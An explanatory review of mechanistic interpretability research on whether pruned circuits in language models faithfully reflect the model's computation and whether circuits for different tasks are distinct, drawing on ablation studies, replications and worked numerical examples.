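A circuit can reproduce the model's output perfectly using a computation that the model never performs. This risk arises because pruning searches through so many subgraphs. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000. If each choice answered 100 two-way questions at random, about 10²⁷ of them would get all 100 right. Subgraphs of a trained network don't answer at random, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the problem. Testing on new prompts filters out circuits that matched the model by chance, but not circuits that consistently follow a rule the model doesn't use.

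Pruning can work like a second round of training. Each deletion changes what the network computes, and an optimiser that chooses thousands of deletions can build a mechanism the original network didn't have. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains subnetworks that perform a task well. Finding such a subnetwork doesn't show how the full network does the task, because the full network never learned it.

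### How contributions cancel out

Suppose three parts of a model, A, B and C, contribute to its preference for the right answer. A adds 6 logits, B subtracts 6 and C adds 2. Ablating a part sets its contribution to zero.

| Parts ablated | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A | −4 |
| B | 8 |
| C | 0 |

A search for the smallest faithful circuit would keep only C, because C alone matches the full model exactly. C also looks necessary, since the preference disappears without it. Yet A and B each have three times as much influence as C, and losing A alone makes the model choose the wrong answer. On a prompt where B subtracts 9 instead of 6, the intact model gets the answer wrong by 1 logit, which a researcher who knew only about C would not expect.

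Such a cancellation would be a coincidence with only three parts, but with thousands, an optimiser can search for groups of deletions whose effects cancel or together correct the output.

### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

The most direct evidence that pruning misleads in this way comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program replication of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as OpenAI had found. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three did. The circuits also looked interpretable.

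Drori then checked whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. In the real task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers a probability of roughly 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task.

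The nonsense task shows what selection can achieve on its own, which a comparison with random circuits does not. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit had to be larger, but worrying that one exists at all. However, the task isn't completely arbitrary, because it still depends on the gender of the name, which the model does represent. The search may therefore have had to create only the last step, from gender to the wrong words.

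Circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the pronoun task, one attention head in the intact model attends from the last token to the name. A pruned circuit for this task contained that head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It therefore doesn't show that the model finds the name by attention.

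Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model, but positive for male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model. In the original, its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question, so it can't have been helping the original model choose the punctuation.

### A hundred runs of the same search

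Drori's last test used a simplified version of the name task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person. In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

- use the pronoun that matches the first name
- use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it must have mostly used the first rule.

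Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss, which was the test used to select circuits. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means that they implemented the second rule, which the model doesn't follow.

Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would probably have removed these circuits. But Drori could see the two rules in advance because the task was simple. For most behaviours, researchers don't know which rival rules give the same answers on their prompts. Variation between runs is a useful warning in such cases, but researchers can only see it if they run the search more than once.

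### Zero ablation and normalisation

The 10-node circuit depends on how Drori removed the other nodes. OpenAI had replaced removed nodes with their average values. Drori found that replacing them with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits, so used zeros from then on. In hindsight, Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes, ten times as many. Zeros may not always give smaller circuits, since a researcher who commented on the post had generally found the opposite. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* warns that both methods put the network in unusual states, so a circuit may reflect how the network compensates for the damage.

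Layer normalisation can also make circuits look smaller. Before each layer and before the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 1. A circuit that keeps only 5 of these nodes writes a total of 1. But if pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 1, the 5 nodes produce the same signal after normalisation as all 50 did.

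To prevent this, Drori recorded the sizes that the intact model divides by and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.1. With the sizes frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This suggests that some small circuits are an amplified sample of a large population of nodes, which supports the view that computation is spread over many weak components.

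Freezing did not reliably make the circuits behave more like the model. On same-gender prompts, it improved the match in the larger of two sparse models but made it worse in the smaller one. Drori was surprised and suggests the search settings may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of an image classifier, uses a less drastic correction. When normalising, it divides by the larger of the intact model's value and the pruned model's, so a weak signal can't be amplified beyond its normal strength. It also trains the circuit to match the intact model's decision instead of the right answer, so the circuit isn't rewarded for doing better than the model. Even so, two identical runs differed on about 3% of the nodes.

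The OpenAI circuits involve another kind of amplification. After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. If the logit for the right answer is 0.6 higher than the logit for the wrong one, the right answer has a probability of 65%. Tripling the logits raises this to 86%, which is about what OpenAI required of a circuit. The researchers say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

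### How far the replication reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that training sparse models is a mistake. The results come from two-layer models on three simple tasks, mostly with zero ablation, so they don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits fail in the same ways. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a better test of faithfulness.

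Designing a better test is difficult. Drori listed the 20 nodes whose individual removal hurt the model most and checked how many of them each circuit contained. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep the network's activations in their usual range, in which case a circuit could reasonably leave them out.

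Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because researchers don't prune the graphs by directly optimising the model's answer. This isn't guaranteed, since a cross-layer transcoder can turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps even without such pruning.

### OpenAI's evidence of necessity

Gao and colleagues showed that the model does badly on a task when they ablate the circuit for that task and leave the rest of the model intact. The model did slightly worse when they removed a larger circuit.

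This doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the model as in the circuit. Part C in the example above passes the same test even though it leaves out the two largest contributions. A circuit can also include the right attention head but be wrong about how that head finds its target.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI leave a similar gap in their defence of mean ablation. They argue that putting a network in unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. This is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but pruning keeps the ablations that give a good score, so it will tend to find the rare cases where an unusual state helps.

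The paper avoids resample ablation because it preserves whatever the two prompts in a pair share. In one task both prompts use the same variable name, so under resample ablation the circuit wouldn't need the nodes that copy the name. Under mean ablation, the circuit has to include them.

The researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Under this standard, swapping two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing should not affect performance. Replacing the value of any node outside the circuit with its value from an arbitrary other text should not affect performance either. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test.

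The researchers' best evidence that the model uses a circuit is still that they predicted two of the model's mistakes from the bracket circuit. A circuit that was only an artifact of the search would be unlikely to predict them. But this is evidence for one circuit, which the researchers also simplified by hand, and not for the average circuit size over 20 tasks.

### Random and adversarial ablation

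A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition had seen the same problem in that work and attributed it to cancellation. The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the excluded nodes, or to use an adversary, a second optimiser that searches for the subset whose ablation raises the loss most. This resembles the test that Bushnaq and colleagues built into their method.

In the example with A, B and C, the two parts outside the circuit can be kept or removed in four combinations. Removing neither or both gives a preference of 2, removing only A gives −4, and removing only B gives 8. An adversary would remove A and show that C alone can't guarantee the right answer. Random ablation can reveal this too, but only if the experimenter compares each result with the full model separately. The four results average 2, the same as the full model's preference, so an experimenter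 who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

The size of the circuit also depends on the test. A circuit that just has to give the right answer needs A and C, because removing B only strengthens the preference, while a circuit that has to match the model's score needs all three parts. C alone would pass the ordinary test.

An adversary with enough freedom could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting meaningless noise on particular inputs, so the commenter's team makes it use one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The commenter also expects the adversarial method to make freezing the normalisation unnecessary. The commenter gave no results for weight-sparse circuits, so we don't know how large OpenAI's circuits would have to be to pass the test. Passing would probably be hard, since a longer search for damaging combinations of ablations broke even the decomposition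 by Bushnaq and colleagues.

### Earlier tests of published circuits

These doubts are older than weight-sparse models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- Preservation: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. The researchers accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
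- Localisation: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers have just added at random.

The tests covered six known circuits. Two were in miniature transformers compiled from programs, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The circuit for repeating earlier text passed the localisation and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for choosing the right name and for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

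The best-known circuits were too large, because they contained unnecessary edges, and also incomplete, because removing the circuits left some of the relevant information in the model. But they were not arbitrary, since both circuits in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing the first two. A circuit passes those two if the data don't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. They also found a problem with testing necessity. Removing the name or year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model under resample ablation, but not under zero ablation. A large drop after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence by itself that the circuit is necessary.

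Miller and colleagues showed in the same year how much the scores depend on the procedure. They list six choices an experimenter must make, including which units to ablate, at which tokens, and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same choices. The name circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on these choices.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing its result by the full model's. Suppose the right name's logit lead over the wrong one is 4.0 in the full model and 3.0 in the circuit on one prompt, and 0.1 and 0.5 on another. Dividing the averages gives 1.75 / 2.05 = 85%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. On the real prompts, a few individual scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit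 matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examined whether the problem is the search or the score. The researchers swapped some parts of circuits from earlier studies for others, which gave them many circuits of the same size without any search. On the task of choosing a later year, they counted a circuit as better if it gave a later year more often on new prompts. When they compared pairs of altered circuits, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs that zero ablation ranked wrongly, the worse circuit gave a later year less often by 26 percentage points on average.

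They attribute this to the altered inputs that the remaining parts receive. To test the explanation, they took 100 pairs of circuits that automated searches had found and the score had ranked wrongly, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that some restoration can nearly always fix the ranking, not that a typical one does. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on resample ablation, so it can't show which circuit the intact model uses.

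### More than one circuit

A model may also contain several circuits that pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly.

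For each circuit, they then counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. For example, XOR can be "x or y, but not both", or it can be "x without y, or y without x". They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

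The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 interpretations with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 with hidden layers of five. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. The method doesn't exclude circuits that merely add a harmless connection to another circuit, so many of the 85 may be variants of each other. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four. Language models perform far more tasks, so their explanations could be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but think it is up to others to show why the problem would disappear in larger models.

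In GPT-2, pruning seems able to find very different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit for the name task and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. Twenty searches without the penalty produced circuits of 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

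The paper explains this by the number of possible sums. Suppose a model has 20 contributions between −1 and 1, and a circuit keeps 10 of them. There are 184,756 such circuits but only about 2,000 different totals to the nearest hundredth, so on average more than 90 circuits share each total. The totals can also differ somewhat, since the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues infer that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their results give reason to doubt this. Removing either circuit from the model left accuracy at about 46%, slightly below guessing. When they removed the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, yet the model could not do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is turned off. Both circuits would also pass tests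 for necessity and sufficiency, so those two tests together can't show which one the model uses.

An even smaller circuit from the same study shows how a search can put a component to a new use. Its three edges run from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that this head suppresses the right name in the intact model. The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably attends equally to every token and suppresses every name it finds. The wrong name would be suppressed more because it occurs twice in the sentence, while the right name occurs once. This explanation is inferred from the wiring and is incomplete. Removing any two of the three edges from the full model cut accuracy to about 31%, which suggests that the model also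 uses them in some other way.

A stricter target reduces the ambiguity. When the researchers ran Edge Pruning on the name task with different random seeds and rewarded only the right answer, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When they rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution, the figure rose to 34%, and the circuits grew from 320 to 499 edges on average. Chen, Jin and colleagues see the greater agreement as a side effect of the target. But we would also expect greater agreement if a target that describes the model's behaviour more completely made the search less likely to produce circuits the model doesn't use.

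### What a reported size must come with

A circuit's size is evidence about the model only if the search could not easily have found an equally small circuit for something the model doesn't do. A direct check is to find a circuit for a nonsense task, using the same method and loss target, and compare the sizes. Drori's 10-node circuit is evidence about the model because the nonsense task took 30 nodes.

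A report of a circuit's size also needs to name the ablation method and give the range of sizes found over repeated searches. The method must also prevent normalisation from amplifying what is left after ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports scores under several ablation methods and checks whether new data samples lead to the same circuit. It also tests the circuit on paraphrased prompts and on prompts with added distractions, neither of which should change the score. These checks show whether a result is stable, but a search could find the same wrong circuit every time.

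Evidence from the intact model therefore matters most. The circuit's nodes should have the same activations there, and its heads the same attention patterns, as when the circuit runs alone. The circuit should also predict what the model does on prompts where rival rules give different answers. The name circuit and OpenAI's bracket circuit have both predicted their models' mistakes on such prompts, but this doesn't establish that either circuit is complete.

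Without such evidence, a better search only finds smaller circuits that pass the test. It doesn't bring the reported size closer to the number of parts the model uses. In the example with A, B and C, the smallest circuit that passes has one part, while the model uses three.

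## Whether circuits for different behaviours are distinct

Small circuits can still share many of their units. CodeLlama's two circuits for logical expressions did, and so did the small traces for unrelated texts. Researchers test how distinct circuits are by counting the units that two circuits share, and by ablating the circuit for one behaviour to see whether the model still shows other behaviours.

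### Overlap and cross-task ablation

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits each contain 100 units and have 40 in common. Together they cover 160 units, so their Jaccard index, J, is 40 / 160 = 0.25. This is lower than the proportion of each circuit's units that also belong to the other, which is 40%. For circuits of equal size, that proportion is 2J / (1 + J).

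Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets of 100 units from a pool of 1,000 would share about 10, giving a Jaccard index (J) of 10 / 190 ≈ 0.05. If two random circuits each contain a proportion k of the units, their expected J is about k / (2 − k). This reaches 0.33 when each circuit contains half of the units, so an overlap means little without the sizes of the circuits.

Measures of overlap weight all units equally, although a few shared ones may be indispensable. Cross-task ablation measures how much removing one task's circuit harms performance on another task. Suppose a model solves 90% of addition problems. Ablating its circuit for addition lowers this to 30%, and ablating its circuit for choosing a name lowers it to 75%. The specificity gap for addition is the difference between these drops, 60 − 15 = 45 percentage points. Both drops are measured on addition, so it doesn't matter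 whether addition is more fragile than other tasks. A gap near zero usually means that ablating the other circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own, but it can also mean that neither ablation does much.

### Six tasks, heads and layers

Li and Subramani applied both tests to two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The first version of their study, from May 2026, covers seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked attention heads and MLP layers by attribution and kept the top few per cent as that prompt's circuit.

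Prompts for the same task mostly use the same components when each circuit contains 10% of the model's components. For most combinations of task and model, 40% to 70% of a prompt's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least 97% of the circuits for that task.

The circuits were not specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and ablating another task's circuit also lowered it by 99% on average. For the hard science questions, the figures were 41% and 40%. In a revised version of the study, with five main models, the average gap between the effects of ablating a task's own circuit and another task's circuit was only 0.7 points.

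In that version, the average overlap between the circuits for different tasks ranged from 0.36 to 0.80, depending on the model and the settings. Chance would give 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the components. But that figure assumes every component is equally likely to be picked, and these searches strongly favoured MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP layers, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of those layers. Any other circuit with 22 MLP layers must share at least 20 of them with it, whatever its task. Zeroing 24 of the 26 MLP layers would also disable almost anything the model can do. So the test could hardly have found separate circuits in this model, even if they existed. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the small number of MLP layers forces circuits to overlap.

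Some of the overlap may also come from the search method. Ranking the components with relevance patching instead of attribution patching gave quite different circuits. In the two Llama models, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. Each method may rank certain components highly regardless of the task, which would make its circuits for different tasks look alike.

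### Six tasks, neurons and features

An MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a layer that would still count as shared if only whole layers were compared. In the revised version, Li and Subramani therefore repeated the tests with individual MLP neurons. They counted a neuron as part of a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

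| Units | Ranking method | Specificity gap with zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap with mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

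The neuron circuits barely overlapped, with values of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, which reached 0.35 to 0.56. Much of the overlap in heads and layers therefore came from using units that were too coarse.

Even so, the neuron circuits were not fully separate. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour questions and both sets of science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Part of this loss probably comes from ablating the neurons of related tasks, since three of the six tasks use a multiple-choice format. The gap between the two kinds of ablation also shrank as the circuits grew, from 29.4 points to 18.1 when the cut-off for each prompt rose from the top 10% of neurons to the top 30%. The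 attention heads were not ablated, so these results don't show whether tasks share heads.

Circuits made of dictionary features separated the tasks no better than circuits made of neurons, though they were about a tenth the size. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested features, the feature circuits had 226 units on average and the neuron circuits had 2,242. The average gap was 28.3% of a task's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

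Circuits made of smaller units were also less consistent within a task. In Gemma 2 2B, the components shared by at least half of a task's prompts made up 91% to 100% of a prompt's circuit, compared with an average of 17% for features and 9% for neurons. Units small enough to differ between tasks therefore mostly differ between prompts for the same task too.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It groups the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. In a social reasoning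 pair, for example, a colleague might take credit for someone's work in one prompt and help change a tyre in the other, so the model should predict a different emotion for each.

Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. On average, the selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Han and colleagues then set the neurons selected for one task to their values on the alternative prompt and tested the other tasks.

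| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain (%) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs, the average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% between domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Some of these tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the within-domain average to 19.1%.

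Similar wording within each domain does not fully explain why the tasks cluster. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. There, the analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Controlling directly for prompt similarity also left part of the pattern unexplained. Similar answers could still contribute to the clustering, since neurons that promote number words would be useful for many of the formal tasks.

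The scoring method favours finding distinct circuits. Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron that responds identically to both prompts in a pair, so general-purpose neurons that do this can't enter any of the 46 circuits. The study therefore shows that the neurons that respond differently to the two prompts are largely separate for different domains, but the domains may still share many of the model's other neurons.

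Two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their neurons, which corresponds to the 12.9% overlap, so the four domains also aren't uniform modules. The overlap between domains is 3.0%, about sixty times the 0.05% expected for random sets of this size, so the domains aren't completely separate.

### Shared parts in a modular network

A network can have specialised parts even when its circuits overlap heavily. Suppose each of ten tasks uses the same 40 units plus 10 of its own. Any two circuits then share 40 of their 60 combined units, an overlap of 0.67, and ablating any one circuit disables all ten tasks. But ablating only the 10 units that belong to one task would leave the other nine tasks intact. Cross-task ablation of whole circuits would miss these specialised parts.

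To look for such parts, Li and Subramani divided the components of each pair of circuits into those the circuits share and those found in only one. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the components that addition shared with another task lowered accuracy by about 97% on addition and about 38% on other tasks. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on other tasks. So addition seems to have a specialised part as well as a shared core. The differences were much smaller for the colour and science questions, so they give little evidence of specialised parts. These comparisons come from the first version of the study and use heads and whole layers as components, so they may miss more specialised parts inside a layer.

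Three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and Li and Subramani examined where they attended on 16 prompts per task. One gave 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, a common pattern that may have little to do with the task. Another gave 74% to the body of the prompt, and often attended to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the name task. This head may retrieve whatever information the task requires, though its attention pattern doesn't show what it copies. The third attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

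Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may be useful in itself, because a model can apply the same retrieval step to a new task without new machinery. Whether a network with a shared core counts as modular depends on the connections as well as the units. A researcher can study a specialised part on its own if the core sends it a simple signal, but the part is hard to understand without the core if the two exchange many signals in both directions across the layers. Ablation can't distinguish these cases, because it shows which units a task needs but not how complicated the signals between them are.

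### Whether a task is the right unit

All these comparisons assume that a task has one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The variants changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. One variant of the name task mentioned three people instead of two. In the entity-binding task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box.

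For each variant, Rai and colleagues found a circuit with 5% of the edges. They then tested it on a second variant and compared its faithfulness there with that of the second variant's own circuit. If it fell short by more than the measured noise, they counted the transfer as a failure.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
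| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mainly describes that task. Some failures were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence always transferred.

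Circuits for two variants of a task may transfer in only one direction even when the model uses a single mechanism, because the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier variant needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not work for three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence for different mechanisms.

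Overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 when both did. Random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.03, so even circuits that failed on each other's variant shared far more edges than expected by chance. A circuit can apparently fail because it lacks a few edges, even if it shares thousands with a circuit that works.

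Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. They then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who treated the mixture as a single task would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

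The same could happen within an ordinary task, and Li and Subramani may have found a case. When they ablated the 256 features common to at least half of the name-task prompts in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy stayed at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

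If tasks are the wrong unit, researchers could instead group prompts by the edges that matter for each one. Rai and colleagues tried this with a clustering algorithm. In all seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, the algorithm mostly put the two variants into different groups. The groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs, while those of random groups did so in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) takes a related approach and measures how consistent a model's circuit is across subtasks.

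The choice of task affects a circuit's size as well as how distinct it is from other circuits. A broad task can have a larger circuit than a single sentence template because it combines several mechanisms, while the template needs only one of them.

### Circuits that combine

If circuits are made of reusable parts, combining them might make it possible to perform new tasks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings. It learned ten operations, including copying a string, reversing it, writing it twice ("repeat") and writing it with the last symbol doubled ("echo"). For each operation, they trained a mask over individual activations that kept the circuit's output close to the full model's.

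The circuits generally overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Some of this may be chance, since the largest circuit kept 39% of the activations and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.24. The smallest circuit, for copying, lay largely inside the others. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42. Yet they performed each other's operations less well than some circuits with lower overlaps did.

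Mondorf and colleagues then took the unions of pairs of circuits, keeping every activation that either circuit included. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo operation, but their union did so correctly 78% of the time. The union of the swap and reverse circuits moved the first symbol to the end correctly 33% of the time. However, the reverse circuit alone reversed 96% of strings correctly, and adding the swap circuit lowered this to 45%.

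The researchers see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. But echoing a string is not an obvious combination of repeating and reversing it. The full model already performs echo with more than 95% accuracy, and a union restores more of that model than either circuit does alone. The gain may come partly from restoring enough of the original network, which could be tested by adding as many randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit as the union adds. The result is also weak evidence about language models trained on ordinary text, because this model is small and learned only these operations, which their designers had built to be compositional.

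### Looking for modules in the graphs

Researchers have also tried to find modules by dividing up circuit graphs. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) aims for a vocabulary of small subgraphs that recur in many tasks and do the same job in each. Using a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers took the parts shared by circuits for different medical tasks and trained a second network to divide them into connected groups of components with similar activity. GPT-4 then described each group's function from the words on which it was most active.

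On four new tasks, a typical group appeared in 32% to 37% of the circuits, compared with at most 21% for groups formed by simpler methods. But descriptions of the groups' functions were no more consistent across tasks than those of random groups. On one task, the consistency score was 0.40 for He and colleagues' groups and 0.39 for random groups drawn from the shared parts. So the method finds parts that recur but doesn't show that they keep the same function. In GPT-2 small, the groups covered 23 of 25 components in the name circuit, but descriptions such as "extracting and assessing contextual relevance" are too vague to confirm what the components do.

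An attribution graph describes only one prompt. A clear cluster in it may show how that computation divides into steps, but we need graphs for other behaviours to see whether those behaviours use the same cluster. Pruning can also make clusters look more separate than they are by deleting the weak edges between them.

Motif counts have similar problems. A motif is a small wiring pattern, such as node A feeding nodes B and C while B also feeds C. Such patterns are common in transformers whether or not the model is modular, because every component's output is available to all later layers. A fair comparison would use random graphs with the same order of layers and the same number of edges per node. Even then, an unusually common motif would not establish modularity, because a densely connected network can also repeat a local pattern.

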